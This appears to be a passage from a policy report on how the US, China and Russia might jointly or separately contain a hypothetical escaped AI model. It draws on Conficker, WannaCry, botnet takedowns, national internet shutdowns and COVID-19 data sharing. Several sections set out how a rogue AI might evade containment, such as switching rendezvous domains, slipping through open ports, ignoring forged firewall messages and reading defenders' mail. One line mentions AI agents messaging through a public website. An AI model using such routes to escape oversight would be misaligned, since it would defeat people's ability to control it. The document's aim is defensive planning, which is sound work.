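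The federal rule for critical infrastructure would also help, because it would require victims to report cyber incidents. The White House was still reviewing the rule on 1 October, according to the National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). A victim would seldom know that an escaped model was responsible, but a federal agency that received several reports might connect them.

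China's deadlines are much shorter. Under the Cyberspace Administration's measures, operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report a serious incident, central government bodies have two, and most other operators have four. Officials who learn of a major attack on critical infrastructure must tell the Cyberspace Administration and the police ministry within another half hour. An operator that took reasonable precautions and reported on time may get a lighter punishment or none, which gives it a reason to admit what happened.

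But the duty to report under the Chinese measures also depends on damage. The least serious incidents that an operator must report include leaks of more than a million people's personal data and direct losses above 5 million yuan. An operator would probably not have to report a copy of the model that rented machines in Guizhou, paid its bills and harmed nobody. Beijing would learn of a large attack hours or days before Washington, but both governments could miss the period before any damage, when a shutdown would be easiest.

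A Chinese laboratory could also face conflicting duties. If its model had users in Illinois, escaped, and injured someone, the laboratory would have to report to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. The attorney general is a law-enforcement official, so Article 36 might require Beijing's approval before the laboratory sent any data stored in China.

Trump could order a faster reporting system himself. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers report on the training and testing of their most powerful models. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, but he could use the same law to demand an immediate account from a laboratory if he already knew which one to ask.

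## Joint action against worms and botnets

In 2009, Chinese and American organisations worked together against Conficker, a worm that had infected millions of computers in nearly every country. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another, and a botnet is a network of infected computers that someone controls remotely. As with a rogue AI, no single government could reach all the copies. Since then, the United States has mostly fought botnets alone or with its allies.

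### How buying names blocked a worm

The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008 and infected computers through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft had released a fix four weeks earlier, but many owners had not installed it.

A botnet controlled from one fixed address stops working when that address is shut down. Conficker's operators got around this by building a formula into the worm. Each day, every infected computer used the date to work out the same list of 250 domain names, mostly gibberish, and tried to contact them. The operators could run the same formula, register any of the names and leave new instructions there.

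Defenders could run the formula too. Krebs (2009), in *Cyber Security Community Joins Forces to Defeat Conficker Worm*, reports that researchers at SRI International, an American research institute, infected test computers and moved their clocks forward to see which domain names the worm would look for on later days. Researchers then registered those names before the operators could and pointed them at their own servers, known as sinkholes, which sent the worm no instructions and recorded the address of every infected computer that made contact. The researchers could not order the worm to delete itself, because it accepted only instructions that carried the operators' cryptographic signature.

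They had to pay to register more names every day. In November 2008 the security company FireEye had used the same method against Srizbi, a botnet that sent spam. FireEye stopped when the costs mounted, and Srizbi's operators regained control of the botnet a day later.

In early February 2009, researchers, Microsoft and the companies that manage domain endings such as .com met in Atlanta with ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names. They agreed to share the work, and ICANN waived its fees. The participants became known as the Conficker Working Group. By 12 February they had registered every name on the worm's lists for the next ten days.

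### What China's registry did

Conficker's second version also used domain names ending in .cn. Only CNNIC, the Chinese registry for those names, could block them all. ICANN staff helped the researchers contact CNNIC.

The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review paid for by the US Department of Homeland Security, reports that working group members worried about getting Chinese cooperation and prepared their request carefully. CNNIC, China's domain registry, which had strong ties to the government, agreed soon after a public holiday ended and blocked all the domain names. According to some analysts, the Chinese authorities also took over names that already had owners, without checking who those owners were.

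The two sides found it harder to share data. Most members of the group sent their sinkhole records to Georgia Tech, an American university they considered neutral. China ran its own sinkhole, and attempts to exchange records between the two countries caused conflict among members. The records showed which computers were infected, so an intelligence agency could have used them to find weakly protected targets in the other country.

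Beijing's willingness to act against Conficker depended on what it had to give up. China lost almost nothing by blocking the gibberish domain names the worm used, whereas sharing evidence was riskier. In the hypothetical case, Beijing would risk less by sharing evidence than by disconnecting data centres.

### From 250 names to 50,000

The operators noticed that the group was blocking them. By early March 2009 researchers had found a new version of the worm that would generate 50,000 domain names a day from 1 April. The names would be spread over at least 110 top-level domains (endings such as .com and .cn), most of which belonged to individual countries. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009) describes blocking these names as a task that seemed impossible at first. The group had less than three weeks to organise it.

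The larger list made the defenders' job 200 times larger, but it also meant that the operators would have to register many names to reach most of their machines. Under the old formula, computers tried all 250 names, so one name that the group overlooked could reach every infected computer that was online. Under the new one, each computer tried only 500 of the 50,000 names. If it chose them at random, one overlooked name would reach about 1 percent of the computers that day, and ten would reach just under 10 percent.

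The group had already made one serious mistake in March, when it failed to register two or three names under the old formula, allowing more computers to download the new version. Nearly a million machines eventually switched to it.

ICANN had never before tried to reach all the national registries in an emergency. It sometimes had the wrong contact details, or reached people who had no authority to act. Some registries wanted a court order, and one accused ICANN of threatening it. Piscitello (2010), an ICANN security specialist, points out in *Conficker Summary and Review* that even a one-day wait for a court can hold up a response when the list of domain names changes daily. The great majority of registries cooperated anyway, and the group blocked all the names for 1 April.

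A week later the operators got around the blockade. The new version could also pass files directly between infected computers, and they used this to install fake antivirus software meant to trick people into paying for it. Some members came to think the 50,000 names had been a distraction. Piscitello concluded that blocking names does not scale, because the attacker can lengthen the list much more easily than defenders can recruit another registry.

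### Where the governments were

Governments played a small part in the Conficker Working Group. One member told The Rendon Group that the US government had shown "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge". Staff from the US national CERT did not join the working group's mailing list until mid-March, and members complained that they gave the government information and got little back. That May, President Obama called the federal response disorganised.

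The member's description was too harsh. The US government funded the SRI research that revealed how the worm worked, and Piscitello says that the FBI, the Secret Service and the Defense Department helped analyse and contain Conficker before the group existed. But none of them led the effort or made the request to China. Several members thought this was an advantage, because American leadership would have made international cooperation more political.

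The Rendon Group interviewed 15 members about the results. All but one thought their group had at least partly succeeded in stopping the operators from using the botnet for a major attack. They were much less satisfied with the attempt to clean infected computers, which some called an "absolute failure". More than a year after the worm appeared, at least five million machines were still infected. The members were judging their own work, and they reviewed a draft of the report before it came out.

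The operators may also have had their own reasons for holding back. *Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned* (Bekker, 2019) summarises an article by the journalist Mark Bowden, who wrote that most experts had come to blame Ukrainian criminals. In his account, the botnet grew far larger than the criminals wanted and attracted so much attention that it became "too hot to use". The group fighting Conficker deserves some credit for that attention, but such pressure works only on people who fear being caught.

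### WannaCry and the leaked American tool

The three countries made no comparable joint effort against WannaCry, the next worm to hit them all hard. On 12 May 2017 it began locking files on Windows computers and demanding payment in bitcoin. It spread by itself, using EternalBlue, a program the NSA had developed to break into Windows. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published the program a month earlier.

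WannaCry infected more than 300,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals, the American delivery company FedEx and Russia's Interior Ministry. Reuters' *US 'should take some blame for cyberattack'* reports that some 30,000 organisations in China had been infected after the first two days. Segal (2017), of the Council on Foreign Relations, explained that China and Russia suffered especially badly because so many people there used pirated copies of Windows, which did not prompt them to install Microsoft's patch.

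Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, halted the WannaCry worm on its first day, partly by accident. He saw that it tried to contact a long nonsense domain that nobody owned, so he registered the domain for about $10 to count infections. The worm was programmed to stop if the domain answered. Its creators may have added this check to frustrate researchers, whose test systems often answer every request. Files already locked stayed locked, but most computers the worm reached afterward were safe.

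The protection worked only on computers that could reach the domain. If China or Russia had cut its networks off from the rest of the world that evening, the worm would have kept spreading inside the country. A government facing a rogue AI would likewise need to know how the system worked to be sure that disconnecting would help.

On 15 May, Putin denied that Russia was responsible and said Microsoft's leadership had identified American intelligence as the original source of the virus. He compared such programs to genies that can harm their creators once out of the lamp, according to Millennium Post's *Putin blames US for global cyber attack*. He also called for political talks on cybersecurity and complained that Washington had backed away from an agreement with Russia.

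Putin went further than Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who had said that the attackers used a method stolen from the NSA, not that the NSA had created the worm. But the method had indeed been stolen from the NSA, and that was enough to put Washington on the defensive.

China's internet regulator was more restrained. It advised people to update their security software and said that the police, several ministries and Chinese security companies were responding, according to Beijing Review's *Cyberspace Authority Warns of Ransomware Attack* (2017). But the state newspaper China Daily said the NSA deserved some of the blame and accused the United States of hindering joint efforts against cybercrime, Reuters reported.

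There is no public evidence that the American, Chinese and Russian governments exchanged data about WannaCry, though national CERTs may have traded technical details without announcing it. A commentary in China-US Focus praised the "simultaneous emergency responses" of Chinese and American companies, but companies can respond at the same time without working together.

Some evidence crossed borders because researchers published it. On 15 May a Google researcher posted a sample of code that WannaCry shared with an older program by North Korea's Lazarus group. The Russian company Kaspersky explained the match the same day. Neither needed a government's permission to publish, and anyone in Beijing could read their findings.

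The United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and Japan formally blamed North Korea that December, seven months after the attack. A senior American official claimed a "very high level of confidence" in the attribution, according to DW's *US and UK blame North Korea for WannaCry cyberattack*. China and Russia did not join the accusation. The best-established fact in the first days, when coordination would have been most useful, was that part of the worm was American. Washington would be in the same position if an American model escaped.

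### Takedowns without Beijing or Moscow

The United States has also dismantled botnets without help from the country where the operators lived. In June 2014 the FBI and partners from more than ten countries disrupted GameOver Zeus, which had infected 500,000 to a million computers and stolen more than $100 million, mainly from bank accounts. American prosecutors charged a Russian, Evgeniy Bogachev, with running it.

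Machines infected with GameOver Zeus passed orders directly to one another, and each kept a list of its neighbours. Investigators put false entries into those lists until the machines were connecting to servers that the investigators controlled. GameOver Zeus also had a back-up formula, like Conficker's, for generating domain names, and some of those names ended in .ru. A US court ordered internet providers in the United States to block the .ru names, so the American authorities didn't need Russia's registry to block them for American users.

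Washington did need Moscow's help to arrest Bogachev. American officials said they were in contact with Russia about him, but Russia never handed him over. In 2015 the Dutch security company Fox-IT reported that somebody had used his botnet to search computers in Georgia, Turkey and Ukraine for government secrets. If a Russian intelligence agency ran those searches, Moscow had a reason to protect him. The REvil arrests of January 2022 show that Russia could act against a gang on its soil when it saw some benefit.

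Washington could hardly have asked Beijing for help with three later operations, because it said the hackers were working for the Chinese state:

- In an operation announced in January 2024, the FBI removed software belonging to the Volt Typhoon group from hundreds of American routers. An owner who restarted a router also undid the FBI's protection against reinfection.
- That September the FBI announced that it had taken over a botnet of more than 200,000 routers, cameras and other devices around the world. It sent them commands that disabled the malicious software. The operators attacked the FBI's servers during the operation but failed to stop it.
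- By January 2025 the FBI had deleted PlugX, a spying program, from about 4,200 computers in the United States.

The PlugX operation began with the French security company Sekoia, which had bought control of an abandoned address that infected machines still contacted. Its researchers found that PlugX would delete itself on command. They could have sent the command worldwide, but altering computers in other countries raised legal problems, so Sekoia offered its data and method to national authorities and let each decide whether to clean the machines in its own country. The FBI worked with the French police and obtained warrants to clean the machines in the United States.

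Rivals could use the same arrangement against a rogue AI. If American engineers found a way to disable the model, Washington could send Beijing the method and leave Chinese engineers to test and apply it. Beijing would have to be satisfied that the method did nothing else, but it would not have to give Americans access to Chinese computers.

More recent operations have followed the older pattern, and no publicly known takedown in 2025 or 2026 brought American, Chinese and Russian authorities together. In May 2025 Microsoft, the US Justice Department, Europol and a Japanese cybercrime centre disrupted Lumma, a password-stealing program whose main developer was reportedly in Russia. They seized or blocked about 2,300 domains, but within weeks security companies saw Lumma's operators returning. In August 2026 American officials acted without China when they seized the domains of two alleged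 Chinese hacking platforms.

| Case | Who acted | Part played by China or Russia | What others asked of them | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker, 2009 | Companies, researchers, ICANN and registries | CNNIC blocked .cn names; Kaspersky joined the group | Block names and share data | No major attack, but millions of machines stayed infected |
| GameOver Zeus, 2014 | FBI, allied police and companies | No known part in the takedown | Help with the suspect | Botnet disrupted, suspect still free |
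| WannaCry, 2017 | Hutchins, Microsoft and national authorities | Domestic responses; Kaspersky published analysis | No known request | Worm halted within a day |
| Volt Typhoon's routers, 2024 | FBI | None; US accused China | Nothing | Hundreds of routers cleaned |
| Botnet of 200,000 devices, 2024 | FBI and allies | None; US accused China | Nothing | Botnet disabled |
| PlugX, 2024–2025 | FBI, French police and Sekoia | None in the US operation | Nothing known from Washington | About 4,200 US computers cleaned |
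| Lumma, 2025 | Microsoft, US, European and Japanese bodies | No known part | No known request | Domains seized, operators returned |

### Why Conficker was an easy case

China's cooperation against Conficker was technical and politically easy. CNNIC did not have to accuse anybody, admit a Chinese failure, endorse an American account of who was behind the worm, or switch off any computer that China wanted to keep running. It could check the request by running the formula itself.

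Blocking names took up registry staff's time, and the formula sometimes produced a name that belonged to a real business. On 13 March, for example, millions of infected machines were due to contact a domain owned by the American company Southwest Airlines. Even a small request is harder to keep meeting when nobody can say when it will end, and some national registries later stopped blocking names for the newest version because of the work and their legal doubts.

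The little effort required only partly explains why China helped. Sharing data on WannaCry would also have been fairly easy, but the three governments are not known to have done it. The Working Group needed CNNIC because nobody else could block every .cn name, whereas Hutchins could register the WannaCry domain by himself. Who asked also mattered. ICANN and the researchers approached a Chinese registry about a worm that nobody had linked to Washington, but by the Monday after WannaCry appeared, Putin was blaming American intelligence.

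The takedowns of Chinese state botnets are weaker evidence about cooperation than their number suggests. The FBI thought the Chinese government was the attacker in those cases, so they don't show how Beijing would respond to a request about a danger to both countries. Conficker is therefore the main example of success among these cases, and one example from 2009 doesn't justify much confidence about 2026.

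Copies of a rogue AI might exchange messages through particular domains or online accounts, as OpenAI's agents did through a German programmers' website in 2026. Past joint action against worms and botnets suggests that Washington should first ask Beijing to block these, which would be a much smaller request than disconnecting data centres. ICANN or a national CERT could make the request, and Chinese engineers could check it against their own traffic. Meanwhile, Washington could decide whether it needed to ask for more.

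### Fixed code and adaptive AI

Conficker could do only what its creators had programmed. Once researchers understood the formula it used to generate domain names, they knew months ahead which names every copy would try. Its creators took about two months to respond to the first blocking efforts with the 50,000-name version, and the defenders then had several weeks before it took effect.

A capable rogue AI might change its methods in hours. It could choose new meeting places without a formula that researchers could extract, and copies in different countries could choose different ones. It probably wouldn't contain an instruction to stop. It might also read the defenders' plans. Members of the Conficker group feared that the worm's author was following their main mailing list, and an AI that had broken into a participant's email could read such a list too.

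Joint action would therefore have to be much faster than it was in 2009. The Chinese registry answered quickly by diplomatic standards, but only after a holiday. Governments would also need to agree in advance on who could block a new address immediately, because they would always be behind if they had to ask for approval after each change.

A rogue AI could be easier to contain than Conficker in one respect. Nobody managed to clean every computer Conficker infected, because it ran on ordinary home and office machines. The most capable AI models need expensive chips, most of which are in data centres with owners, electricity bills and customer records. There are far fewer data centres to search, and disconnecting one could stop many copies of the AI at once. But a government would give up much more by disconnecting a data centre than China did by blocking a list of meaningless domain names.

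## Cutting off national networks instead of acting jointly

A government that distrusts a warning about a rogue AI can still cut its own networks off from the rest of the world without a rival's evidence or cooperation. Russia has practiced this the most, China sends its foreign traffic through a few state-controlled gateways, and the United States would have to give orders to many private companies. But isolation only blocks traffic at the border, so it wouldn't remove the copies of the AI that, in the hypothetical case, are already running in all three countries.

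### Russia's filters and approved sites

Russia's "sovereign internet" law of 2019 let the state control internet traffic centrally. The law made telecommunications companies install a system that filters and blocks packets of data, according to *The Great Russian Firewall* (2025), a report from the Polish research institute OSW. *Kremlin Tests Out Its ‘Nuclear Option’ for the Internet in Russia* (Zair-Bek, 2026) describes boxes on every internet provider's network that open passing packets and search them for traces of banned content.

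Roskomnadzor, Russia's communications regulator, holds yearly exercises to check that important services would keep working if the country were cut off from the outside world. In December 2024 it cut parts of the North Caucasus off from the foreign internet, and the disruption in Dagestan lasted nearly 24 hours, according to The Record's *Russia disrupts internet access in multiple regions to test ‘sovereign internet’* (2024). People lost access to WhatsApp, YouTube and Google, and to some services of the Russian company Yandex, TechSpot (2024) reported. Some VPNs, encrypted connections that hide which sites a person visits, still got through, and a rogue AI might need only one such route abroad.

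The central bank had told financial institutions about the exercise on 13 November, about three weeks before it took place, according to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Russia Ramps Up Internet Censorship*. In an emergency, banks would not have that time to prepare.

Russia has much more experience of shutting down mobile internet. According to Carnegie Politika (2025), the authorities have done so about 2,000 times a month since May 2025, officially because Ukrainian drones navigate by phone masts. During a shutdown, phones can reach only a "whitelist" of approved sites. RFE/RL's *Moscow's Digital Lockdown* reports that a law Putin signed in February 2026 requires operators to suspend service when the FSB asks and exempts them from liability. Moscow could use this power in an AI emergency without first having to persuade the companies.

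A whitelist is harder to evade than a list of banned sites. Zair-Bek explains that disguised traffic can slip past a filter that looks for banned content, but disguise doesn't help if the destination isn't on the approved list. A rogue AI would have the same difficulty unless it ran on an approved company's machines. Yandex and VK, whose services are on the list, both rent out computers.

In March 2026 the authorities used whitelists on a large scale in Moscow for the first time. Taxi apps, car sharing and parking payments stopped working properly, and RFE/RL reported that even approved sites became inaccessible. The Insider's *They destroyed all of Moscow’s competitive advantages* describes a clothing shop near the Kremlin that could take only cash because its registers, though working, could not reach loyalty-card data that another company stored elsewhere. Officials deciding what to disconnect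 could easily miss a dependency like that.

Estimates of the cost vary widely. Zair-Bek cites the newspaper Kommersant, which estimated that Moscow businesses lost 3 to 5 billion roubles over five days, or at most 1 billion (about $12 million) a day. According to The Moscow Times (2026), the Internet Protection Society, whose director campaigns against the restrictions, calculated that mobile outages alone cost Moscow 4.8 billion roubles a day at their peak.

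The research group Top10VPN estimated that 37,166 hours of internet disruption cost Russia $11.9 billion in 2025, The Moscow Times reported. Top10VPN's *Government Internet Shutdowns Cost $8 Billion in 2019* used a calculator based on national economic statistics. If the group used the same method for 2025, the $11.9 billion is a modelled estimate rather than a count of actual losses.

The Russian authorities have continued to use whitelists despite the cost. On 27 October 2026 they began three days of restrictions in central Moscow while Putin attended two summits there, according to the Russian station Business FM.

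Cutting off phones would do little against a rogue AI, because data centres connect through fixed lines. Fixed-line networks would be harder to isolate. Zair-Bek notes that Russia has thousands of independent operators and dozens of points where they exchange traffic, whereas traffic leaving Iran or Belarus passes through one or a few state-controlled bottlenecks. He thinks Moscow would impose total isolation anyway if it believed the regime's survival was at stake, as Iran did in January 2026.

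### Ten months in Xinjiang, 74 minutes at the border

China has fewer international gateways to shut down. A few state-owned carriers handle nearly all of its international traffic, mainly through Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou. The Great Firewall, the country's filtering system, already inspects traffic that crosses the border.

The longest Chinese cut-off was regional. After deadly riots in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, in July 2009, the authorities cut off more than 20 million people across a sixth of the country's land from the internet, according to the Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Trapped in A Virtual Cage*. They also blocked text messages and overseas calls. People could still open websites hosted in Xinjiang and a number of government sites elsewhere, according to a resident's account in Global Voices' *China* (2010). The regional government announced on 14 May 2010 that it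 had fully restored the internet (McDonald, 2010, *China says Internet fully restored in Xinjiang*).

During those ten months, some residents travelled to Jiayuguan and other towns just outside the region to get online, according to OpenNet Initiative's *China's Self-Defeating Censorship* (2010). Wired's *The Strange Death of the Uyghur Internet* (2022) reports that the Uyghur Human Rights Project estimates over 80 percent of Uyghur websites never came back. The arrests of people who ran them must have contributed to this loss. There seems to be no published estimate of the economic cost.

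Xinjiang shows that Beijing can isolate one region for a long time. In the hypothetical case, it could cut off Guizhou and leave the rest of China online. But companies all over China store data in Guizhou, so they would lose services too. And if local sites stayed reachable, as they did in Xinjiang, the AI could still spread from one Guizhou data centre to another.

The most recent break at China's border was much shorter, lasting from about 00:34 to 01:48 Beijing time on August 20, 2025. Wu (2025) measured it from both sides of the border in *Analysis of the GFW's Unconditional Port 443 Block on August 20, 2025*. The Great Firewall broke every cross-border connection that used port 443, the port number for encrypted websites. This cut off most foreign websites and disrupted services that depend on servers abroad, including Apple's and Tesla's, according to TechRadar's *China cut itself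 off from the global internet for an hour* (2025).

When a computer in China tried to open a connection, the firewall blocked it by sending the computer a forged message, which appeared to come from the foreign server and instructed it to end the attempt. Wu could not match these messages to any known part of the firewall, and suspected a new or misconfigured device. Nobody outside the Chinese government knows whether the block was a test, a mistake or something else, and there seems to be no estimate of its cost.

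The block would have been a poor barrier against a rogue AI. Wu found that port 22, which engineers use to control remote machines and copy files to them, still worked, so an AI could have sent itself across the border through it. Wu's recordings also show the foreign server's real reply arriving in China after the forged messages. An AI that controlled the machines at both ends might have programmed them to ignore the forgeries.

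China could block far more than one port, but the episode shows only that equipment at the border can disrupt a huge number of connections at once.

### American companies and a law from 1934

The United States has no government filter at every internet provider and no small set of government-controlled gateways. Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, points out that the internet has no on/off switch, so a shutdown would depend on what a president could order private companies to do.

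Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 is the law usually cited as letting a US president cut off networks. It allows the president to "cause the closing of any facility or station for wire communications", which Brookings' *Could Donald Trump claim a national security threat* interprets as including internet networks. The Obama administration told Congress that the section already gave it enough authority to direct internet providers in an emergency.

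No president had directly applied the section to the internet when Next TV published *Rosenworcel Warns of Potential Presidential Ability to Shut Down the Internet*. Jessica Rosenworcel, then at the Federal Communications Commission, thought a president would need only an attorney general's opinion to do so. The legal scholar Laura West calls that broad reading hasty and argues that existing law is "wholly inadequate" for isolating networks during a massive cyberattack. A company ordered to isolate its network might ask a court to decide which reading is right, and the AI could keep spreading in the meantime.

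Section 706 also creates a diplomatic problem, because the president must proclaim a state or threat of war involving the United States before closing wire networks under it. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) says the Act does not define "war" in a way that would restrain a president, so Trump could probably make the proclamation about a rogue AI. Officials in Beijing and Moscow would hear the president announce a threat of war and then see American networks shut down.

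The companies could also act voluntarily. The largest networks announce to other networks which addresses they can reach, and Vermeer thinks the country might become isolated if all the large American networks withdrew those announcements. Nobody has tried this, and there seems to be no published estimate of the cost. Other countries would bear part of it, because much of the world's traffic passes through American buildings. By one estimate, 50 to 70 percent of world traffic in 2016 went through data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia.

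### RAND's analysis of a worldwide shutdown

Vermeer's RAND paper asks whether Washington could shut down the entire internet by itself. That is a bigger task than isolating one country, but it relies on some of the same methods. He considers three:

- **Withdrawing routes.** If all the largest networks in the world stopped announcing their addresses, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. Washington would need control of almost all of them at the same moment, and most are probably outside the United States. Automatic systems might also reverse the change.
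- **Shutting down the name system.** Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of the system that turns names like example.com into numerical addresses. Nine have their headquarters in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so Vermeer considers this the more manageable option. But other servers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. An AI could also use the numerical addresses directly.
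- **Disconnecting cables and exchanges.** There are more than 1,000 internet exchanges and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 or 20 biggest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites and the private lines of large companies would still connect much of the world.

Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and delete its copies, and coordinate that work without the internet. Vermeer also thinks a very capable AI might set up new routes through machines it already controls, which would weaken the first method in particular.

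He considers two kinds of specialised AI for the deletion. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. "Hunter/killer AI" would look for copies of the rogue AI and remove them. It could draw on whole data centres while the rogue AI had to steal its resources, but it might need so much independence that people could lose control of it too.

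Vermeer calls both ideas highly speculative and does not explore a problem they would create for rivals. A program that broke into Chinese machines to delete an American AI would look like an American worm, and Beijing would have no quick way to check what else the program did.

### What isolation would do to a rogue AI

How much a country gains from cutting off its network depends on how many copies of the rogue AI it already has. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China has 10 copies, that the number there doubles every day, and that 5 more arrive from abroad daily. After five days China has 475 copies if it stays connected and 320 if it disconnects at the start, about a third fewer. If China has no copies at first, it ends up with 155 if it stays connected and none if it disconnects.

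A country therefore benefits most from cutting off its network if the AI has not reached it or if it has already removed the AI's copies. For the three countries in the hypothetical case, isolation would help mainly once each had begun to find and shut down the copies inside it. Isolation could also prevent copies in different countries from coordinating, though each copy could still attack local targets by itself.

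Isolation would also hurt the defenders. A national cut-off could block the kind of comparison between companies that revealed the cause of the Hugging Face break-in. Chinese engineers might also lose access to software fixes and to the American laboratory that knew the model best. Governments could keep a few links open for this work, but they would have to set them up beforehand, and the AI might find them.

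### How a cut-off looks from abroad

A country that planned to launch a large cyberattack might disconnect itself first, to make retaliation harder. Disconnecting would also stop foreign intelligence agencies from watching the country through its networks, just when they most wanted to know what it was doing. If China suddenly cut its foreign connections during a crisis over Taiwan, American commanders would have to consider that an attack might be coming.

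Analysts would also consider other explanations. China isolated Xinjiang because of domestic unrest, and Russia shuts down mobile service so often that another regional outage would hardly stand out. Analysts would also look at troops, ships and aircraft. But cutting all foreign traffic at once would be new for either country, and even stranger for the United States.

### Acting separately with a short warning

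The strongest argument for separate national action is that it can begin before anyone establishes who is responsible. Players in the RAND games run by Smith and colleagues needed to know who was responsible before they dealt with other countries. A government acting alone doesn't have to hand over logs, admit inspectors or believe a rival's account.

Each government would also choose its own targets. Beijing might still overreact to a false alarm, but it would control how much it disconnected and for how long. Without a joint command, the three governments wouldn't lose time negotiating who is in charge.

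Vermeer's conclusions give this argument some support. He thinks that planning before a crisis could allow rapid "local, regional, and national responses" in place of a drastic American action with worldwide effects. He means responses that governments have coordinated, so he would not endorse three countries acting without knowing what the others were doing. But even with very little coordination, they could do better than with no plan.

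A government acting separately could sensibly do much less than black out the whole country. It would first disconnect data centres where it found signs of the AI, then restrict traffic in the surrounding regions, and block traffic across the national border only if that failed. American engineers could publish the model's fingerprints so that every country searched for the same files. Russia's experience with whitelists suggests that each government should also test beforehand which hospitals, banks and power companies would stop working under these restrictions.

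This approach fails if one country does nothing, because neither the United States nor China could force Russia to remove the copies on its territory. A country could also exaggerate how many copies it had removed, or keep one to study. Acting separately postpones these problems, so it is useful in the first hours but much less so after a week.

Rivals would still need to warn each other about cut-offs big enough to be visible abroad. There is no public agreement among the three that requires this. A short notice could cover the essentials:

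1. When the cut-off starts, which networks it affects and how long it might last.
2. That the reason is an AI incident, and that the sender is not preparing an attack.
3. Which links will stay open, including hotlines and the lines that carry missile-launch notices.
4. That the sender will give another warning before it reconnects.

The notice should arrive before the networks are cut off, even if only ten minutes before, because a rival's armed forces may start to react as soon as they detect the cutoff. Washington could send the notice to Moscow through the risk-reduction centre and to Beijing through the AI incident channel, once that channel is working. The recipient would only have to acknowledge the notice.

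An attacker could send the same notice, so no government should relax its defences because of it. The notice would be more credible if the sender kept its missiles, ships and aircraft at their normal readiness, which other countries can partly observe. Washington would find this difficult if it had just proclaimed a threat of war to make its own companies disconnect. It would do better to ask the companies to act voluntarily first, or to have Congress create an AI emergency power that does not mention war.

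Reconnecting national networks would require more trust than disconnecting them. If China had removed its copies of the AI and the United States had not, restoring the links between them could let the AI back into China. China could reopen a few links at a time and watch for the AI's traffic, but before restoring normal service it would want to know what the United States had found in its own data centres.

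## COVID-19 and the sharing of data when blame is at stake

Before reconnecting its networks, a government would want other countries' records of the incident, which might also show who was at fault. China has faced this problem since late 2019, when doctors in Wuhan found the first known cases of COVID-19. Other countries needed Chinese data to fight the disease, but some of it might also have shown whether the outbreak began with an animal or a laboratory accident.

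### Nine days in January 2020

The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, learned of the outbreak on 31 December 2019. According to its later timeline, staff at its Beijing office found a notice on the Wuhan health authority's website. The WHO asked China for details the next day, and Chinese officials replied on 3 January.

Scientists abroad needed the virus's full genetic sequence to design tests and vaccines. The Associated Press reported in June 2020 that the Wuhan Institute of Virology had decoded it by 2 January, and that two other government laboratories had done so within days. But on 3 January the National Health Commission barred laboratories from publishing anything about the virus without permission.

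Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist in Shanghai, finished sequencing the virus's genome on 5 January. On 11 January he let Edward Holmes, a colleague in Australia, post the sequence online. The Wuhan institute had had its own sequence for nine days by then. The authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification" on 12 January.

China's State Council Information Office states in *Covid-19 Prevention, Control and Origins Tracing* (2025) that the virus was identified on 8 January and that China gave the genome to the WHO four days later, on 12 January.

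Part of the delay had a more mundane cause. Documents that a US congressional committee released in 2024 show that a researcher in Beijing had sent a nearly complete sequence to GenBank, an American public database, on 28 December. GenBank's staff asked for missing technical details, got no answer and deleted the submission in January without publishing it.

### The first 174 patients

The WHO and China sent a joint team to Wuhan in early 2021 to study the origin of the virus. Chinese officials told the team of 174 people who had fallen ill in the city in December 2019. According to WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), by its scientific advisory group, 33 percent of the patients for whom information was available had links to the Huanan seafood market, 23 percent had links to another market and 45 percent had no link to any market.

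Those percentages are hard to interpret without the individual records. Under the first official case definition, a link to the Huanan market could help a patient qualify as a case, so doctors may have missed people who had never been there. Outside researchers who had each patient's symptoms, test results and movements could check how much the definition had distorted the percentages.

Dominic Dwyer, an Australian doctor on the team, told reporters in February 2021 that it had asked for the raw records and received only a summary. Liang Wannian, who led the Chinese side, replied that everyone had seen the database in Wuhan, but that Chinese law did not allow some data to be copied or taken away. Both accounts could be true, because looking at data on a screen with one's hosts is not the same as analysing it independently. American engineers who asked for the logs in Guizhou might likewise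 be allowed to view them but not to take copies.

### Data that disappeared and came back

In March 2020 researchers at Wuhan University deposited genetic data from early patients in an American archive. Three months later they asked the archive to withdraw the data, which its rules allowed depositors to do. In 2021 Jesse Bloom, an American biologist, recovered 13 partial sequences from copies in Google's cloud storage. He said the sequences did not settle where the virus came from. The Wuhan researchers then put the data in a Chinese database, and a Chinese official said they had withdrawn it from the archive because of a journal's editing change.

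In early 2023, China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention uploaded a more important set of genetic data, from swabs that its staff had taken at the Huanan market in January 2020. Scientists abroad downloaded the files and contacted the Chinese team, after which the files became inaccessible. The Chinese scientists released the data again when they published their paper that April.

The files showed that stalls where swabs had tested positive for the virus also contained DNA from raccoon dogs and other animals that can catch it. The advisory group calls this the most compelling evidence of a possible spread from animals to people, though it does not prove that the animals were infected. So for three years the Chinese authorities had held back evidence that might have helped them answer the accusation of a laboratory leak.

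Chinese officials may have been worried about a different embarrassment. WHO's advisers note that Chinese law prohibits the wildlife trade in such markets, which could make officials reluctant to document it. A government that withholds evidence may be hiding something other than what its accusers suspect. In the hypothetical case, the operator of a data centre in Guizhou might refuse to share its logs because they would reveal that it had bought American chips in violation of export controls.

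### What the WHO's advisers could not get

The advisory group published its assessment on 27 June 2025, after more than three years of work. It concluded that the available evidence favoured an animal origin, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident. Its members never had the original raw data from any source.

| Evidence | Holder | Position in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 508 virus sequences from patients in January and February 2020 | Chinese national database | Not released |
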